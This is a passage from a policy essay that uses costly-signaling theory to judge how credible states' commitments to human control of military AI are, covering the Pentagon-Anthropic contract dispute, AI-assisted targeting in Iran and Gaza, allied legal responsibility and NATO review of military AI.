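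Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that two separate questions were involved: when the state pays, and whether the cost depends on keeping its word. Combining the answers gives four kinds of signal. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | An example for AI |
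|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Building test ranges and laboratories |
| Instalment | Later | No | Keeping accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it can earn the cost back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

In Quek's experiments, tied hands, sunk costs and instalments made a signal more believable than a costless one only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. However, the experiments measured what people found credible, and people can misjudge credibility.

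This theory is hard to apply to promises about AI. Fearon was mostly concerned with leaders who want to show that they will act, for instance that they will fight for an ally. Spending a lot of money shows that a leader cares. But a promise of human control is a promise to hold back, and spending money on AI doesn't show that. A state that meant to let software choose its targets would want a good test range even more than a state that didn't. Allies would see the range as evidence of competence, which they care about, but a rival would learn very little from it about restraint.

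The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a similar case. Hegseth proposed it in the autumn of 2026, and a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Chinese planner could fairly conclude that the United States is serious about fighting with autonomous systems, but could not tell from a new headquarters whether officers will approve what those systems do.

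Tying hands suits promises of restraint better, but it works only if somebody will impose the penalty. The Pentagon's January AI strategy set a public deadline of July for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) points out that the department missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. If nobody penalizes a department for missing a public deadline, its other public commitments on AI probably don't bind it very tightly either.

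### Laws and published rules

A law is harder to abandon than a policy because a government usually has to repeal it in public. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force. Such a law would barely constrain an administration that already meant to keep people involved, but one that didn't would have to break the law and risk officials testifying about it, or ask Congress to change it while other countries watched.

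So far, American law on military AI mostly requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes two such duties. If the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. As of April, Congress had passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be. These reporting duties make it harder to deceive Congress, but a foreign government benefits only if the committees publish what they learn.

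The same law on human control would also be a weaker signal in China. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so a leader who broke it would have much less to fear from either. Beijing could still make a commitment harder to abandon by stating it to foreign audiences, for example by including the Shenzhen clause in its own readout.

Published weapons rules are easier to change than laws, and readers often misunderstand them. Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and experts keep citing an American requirement for a "human in the loop" that doesn't exist. The US directive on these weapons calls for human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service explains that a person can exercise it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A rival that saw an American weapon choose its own target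 might therefore accuse the United States of breaking a commitment it had not made.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It is quite believable on this point because governments usually have little reason to invent unflattering admissions, and one that wanted only to look responsible would have claimed to have the requirement.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A state can also accept limits in its contracts to buy AI. The American armed forces did so until early 2026, when their dispute with Anthropic over those limits became public. Most of the details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

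American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening to label it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions. When the deadline came, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out.

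The Pentagon said the military must be able to use the model for every lawful purpose. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials could call for permission in real time if they needed an exception.

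Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Anthropic said that operational decisions were the military's job, that it wanted no part in them, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. When the government threatened the company, Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position.

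The courts have disagreed, partly because two different statutes are involved. In August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. On 13 October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

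### What a foreign observer could fairly conclude

The Pentagon's hard fight against Anthropic's terms is only weak evidence that it wants Claude to run autonomous weapons, because a department with no such plan might have fought just as hard to stop a supplier from writing its rules. Suppose that 95% of governments with the plan would have refused the terms, and that 60% of governments without it would have refused on principle. A government with the plan is then about 1.6 times as likely to refuse as one without it, so an observer who started with a 20% suspicion should raise it to about 28%. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

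The dispute is much better evidence about Anthropic. The company told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, and it kept its two limits anyway. A company that didn't believe in them would probably have dropped them. Michael argued that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity, and if the refusal attracted customers, the true cost was lower than it looked. But Anthropic's sincerity isn't evidence of how the armed forces will behave, because by May the Pentagon had agreements with other AI companies and could use their models instead.

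The old limits were also a poor signal of the Pentagon's intentions while they were in force. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only as written terms. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or how it used Claude, and couldn't change or switch off a model after delivery. The company would have learned that an officer had broken the terms only if somebody told it. A buyer who planned to break the terms could therefore sign the contract almost as easily as one who planned to keep them.

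A supplier has more power to enforce limits when the customer's work runs on the supplier's computers. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It did so only after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had by then moved the data elsewhere.

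OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing who controls the layer and whether the Pentagon can turn it off.

Foreign observers probably learned most from the litigation. The record contains sworn statements that each new Claude model goes through security tests and independent evaluation by the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers before operational use, and that a deployed model doesn't change by itself. These statements came from a company with a stake in the case, but the government had every reason to rebut them and didn't. Few press releases about responsible AI are open to that kind of challenge from a legal opponent.

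### AI in the war with Iran

The United States still used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry, citing *The Washington Post*, write that Central Command used the model through Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By Pentagon figures, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

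Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the official position that humans make the final decisions. This claim is stronger than Directive 3000.09 would require, and the directive may not apply. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways' *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, because such software isn't a weapon.

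Critics doubt that a final decision by a human means much at this speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The target counts alone don't settle the question, because nobody has published how many officers there were. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which seems unmanageable for a single officer, but ten officers on duty around the clock could each spend about 14 minutes on a target. Planners had probably also prepared many of the opening targets before the war. Kane and Chaudhry mention a later figure of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave the same ten officers under three minutes per target.

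Trump announced the operation himself, so it would have satisfied the narrow version of the later Shenzhen understanding, however quickly officers approved the targets.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, a missile strike destroyed a girls' primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 160 people had died, most of them children. Trump at first blamed Iran. In March *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had apparently relied on old intelligence that treated the school as part of the base, although a fence had separated the two for years.

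Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether AI had helped to select the school, and critics saw the strike as a warning about automated targeting. No public evidence seems to show that AI chose the school or put it on the list, but the evidence doesn't rule out an AI role. The American military used AI to generate and rank targets on the day of the strike, and a system that ranks targets from an old database will include the database's errors in its rankings.

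An AI tool might also have prevented the strike, for example by comparing the database with recent satellite images and detecting a playground. If the armed forces had such a tool and nobody used it, a rule requiring more human involvement would not obviously have saved the children. The useful questions are who last checked the building's entry, what images they looked at, and whether anyone had time to look again. Only the American military can answer them, and it has little incentive to do so publicly.

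### Israeli targeting in Gaza

The evidence about Israel comes mainly from people who say they took part in the targeting. In November 2023 the Israeli armed forces described a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets for analysts to check. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on another system, Lavender. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, even though the army's own check had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

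Israel's armed forces denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that it didn't produce a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. So the two sides agree that the system exists but disagree about what officers did with its output.

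The size of the list doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each name, because a large intelligence service could have done either a quick or a slow review in about five weeks. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in under five weeks.

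The officers' testimony deserves more weight than the denial because they risked punishment for talking, while the armed forces would have issued much the same denial whether or not it was true. The testimony doesn't deserve complete trust, since outsiders can't question the officers and six people may not have seen how other units worked. For Minab, a mistake and the use of AI are both confirmed, but no connection between them has been established. There is a detailed account of how people and software worked together in Gaza, but the government disputes it.

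### From a wrong strike back to the decision

Most outside observers see only the result of a strike. In a hypothetical example, a targeting system proposes 1,000 targets, ten of which are wrong. Officers who study each target independently catch 80% of the wrong ones, while officers who merely approve the list catch 10%. The careful officers still have about an 89% chance of letting at least one wrong strike through, and the others are practically certain to do so.

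A single wrong strike therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.89. An observer who thought it equally likely that the officers judged carefully or merely approved should now put a 47% chance on careful judgment. A destroyed school barely helps distinguish between the two kinds of officer, though it feels like much stronger evidence and may be strong evidence that something went badly wrong.

The total number of mistakes would be more informative. Careful officers would let through two wrong targets on average, and the others would let through nine. To use that total, an observer would need to find nearly every wrong strike and know how many wrong targets the system had proposed. Even then, the total may not help if the mistakes come from bad data. If an old map labels a school as a barracks, an officer who studies it for ten minutes will approve the strike, just like one who looks for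 ten seconds.

### What allies risk by helping

Allies that share intelligence, bases and equipment with a partner may share the blame for what it does. Under Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that assists another's unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state had done it. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007. The Commission's commentary adds a requirement that the assisting state intend to make the unlawful act easier, though lawyers disagree about how much that changes the rule.

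An ally that supplies satellite images for a strike on a building it knows is a school in use would bear serious responsibility. Suppose instead that it knows only that its partner's software mislabels one building in a hundred. It expects some of its images to contribute to a wrong strike, but it doesn't know which. It is unclear whether that counts as knowing the circumstances, and no international court seems to have decided a case like it.

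Unfortunately, under this rule an ally's lawyers may prefer not to ask for a partner's error rates, because knowing them could make the ally responsible. Deliberately avoiding the truth is a weak defence, but a government that never sought the figures is harder to sue than one that has them.

Rules based on risk give allies a better reason to examine a partner's conduct. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because there was a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war. The ruling didn't require proof that the government knew about any particular strike. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court left the decision to the government but told it to reassess the export licence.

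Britain made a similar judgment in the war with Iran. It didn't let American forces use British bases for the opening strikes, but on 1 March it agreed to let them use the bases for what it called a limited defensive purpose, striking Iranian missiles at their source. The distinction concerned the legal basis for using force, not AI. Still, the case shows that an ally's lawyers can affect an operation while it is happening, which no foreign inspector could do.

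### NATO's principles and joint trials

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A year later it created a Data and AI Review Board with a representative from each member. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard meant to help governments and companies check that new AI projects follow the principles and international law.

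The board is mostly a place to agree on methods. It can't enter a member's bases or forbid a weapon, and it seems to have published no finding that a named system passed or failed. NATO also now buys the kind of software it might have to judge. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven Smart System for its own military headquarters, after a procurement of only six months. A European officer who uses Maven every day should know far better than any satellite analyst how much people check its recommendations, but the officer's government would find it awkward to say that the checking is inadequate.

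Allies have also run joint trials. In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States tested a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles at Upavon, in southern England, under their AUKUS partnership. The vehicles searched for military targets together, and the teams exchanged AI models and retrained them during flights. In a later trial in Australia, they tested whether autonomous vehicles could keep working under electronic attack. The governments published descriptions of both trials but apparently no error rates. Readers can learn that the allies are able to share a targeting model, but not how often it mistook civilian vehicles for military ones or whether operators noticed.

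*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that states that endorsed the Political Declaration could share results from evaluations and *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Close allies are more likely to do this than the whole group of endorsing states, because the results can reveal a model's weaknesses.

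### Why allies with access stay quiet

An ally usually gets its information under secrecy agreements and could lose access if it complained publicly. It may also depend on the partner for aircraft, intelligence or protection. When Spain refused to let American forces use its bases against Iran in March 2026, Trump threatened to cut off trade, and other allies will have noticed. Many would rather raise a problem privately, which may also work better, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent ally is satisfied or has complained privately and succeeded.

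An ally's silence is weak evidence that a state is keeping its principles. If allies would publicly criticise 15% of violations and would never criticise a state that complied, their silence should lower an observer's estimate of the chance of a violation from 20% to only about 18%. Praise is no better as evidence, since an ally would offer it whether or not the state complied.

A change in cooperation is more informative because the ally loses something by it. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought the American strikes on the boats were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and the British government wouldn't discuss intelligence matters. If the report was right, Britain is unlikely to have risked harming a valuable relationship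 over a minor doubt. A rival reading the story could reasonably conclude that an ally with unusually good access distrusted the legal case for the strikes, but it couldn't tell how the boats had been selected.
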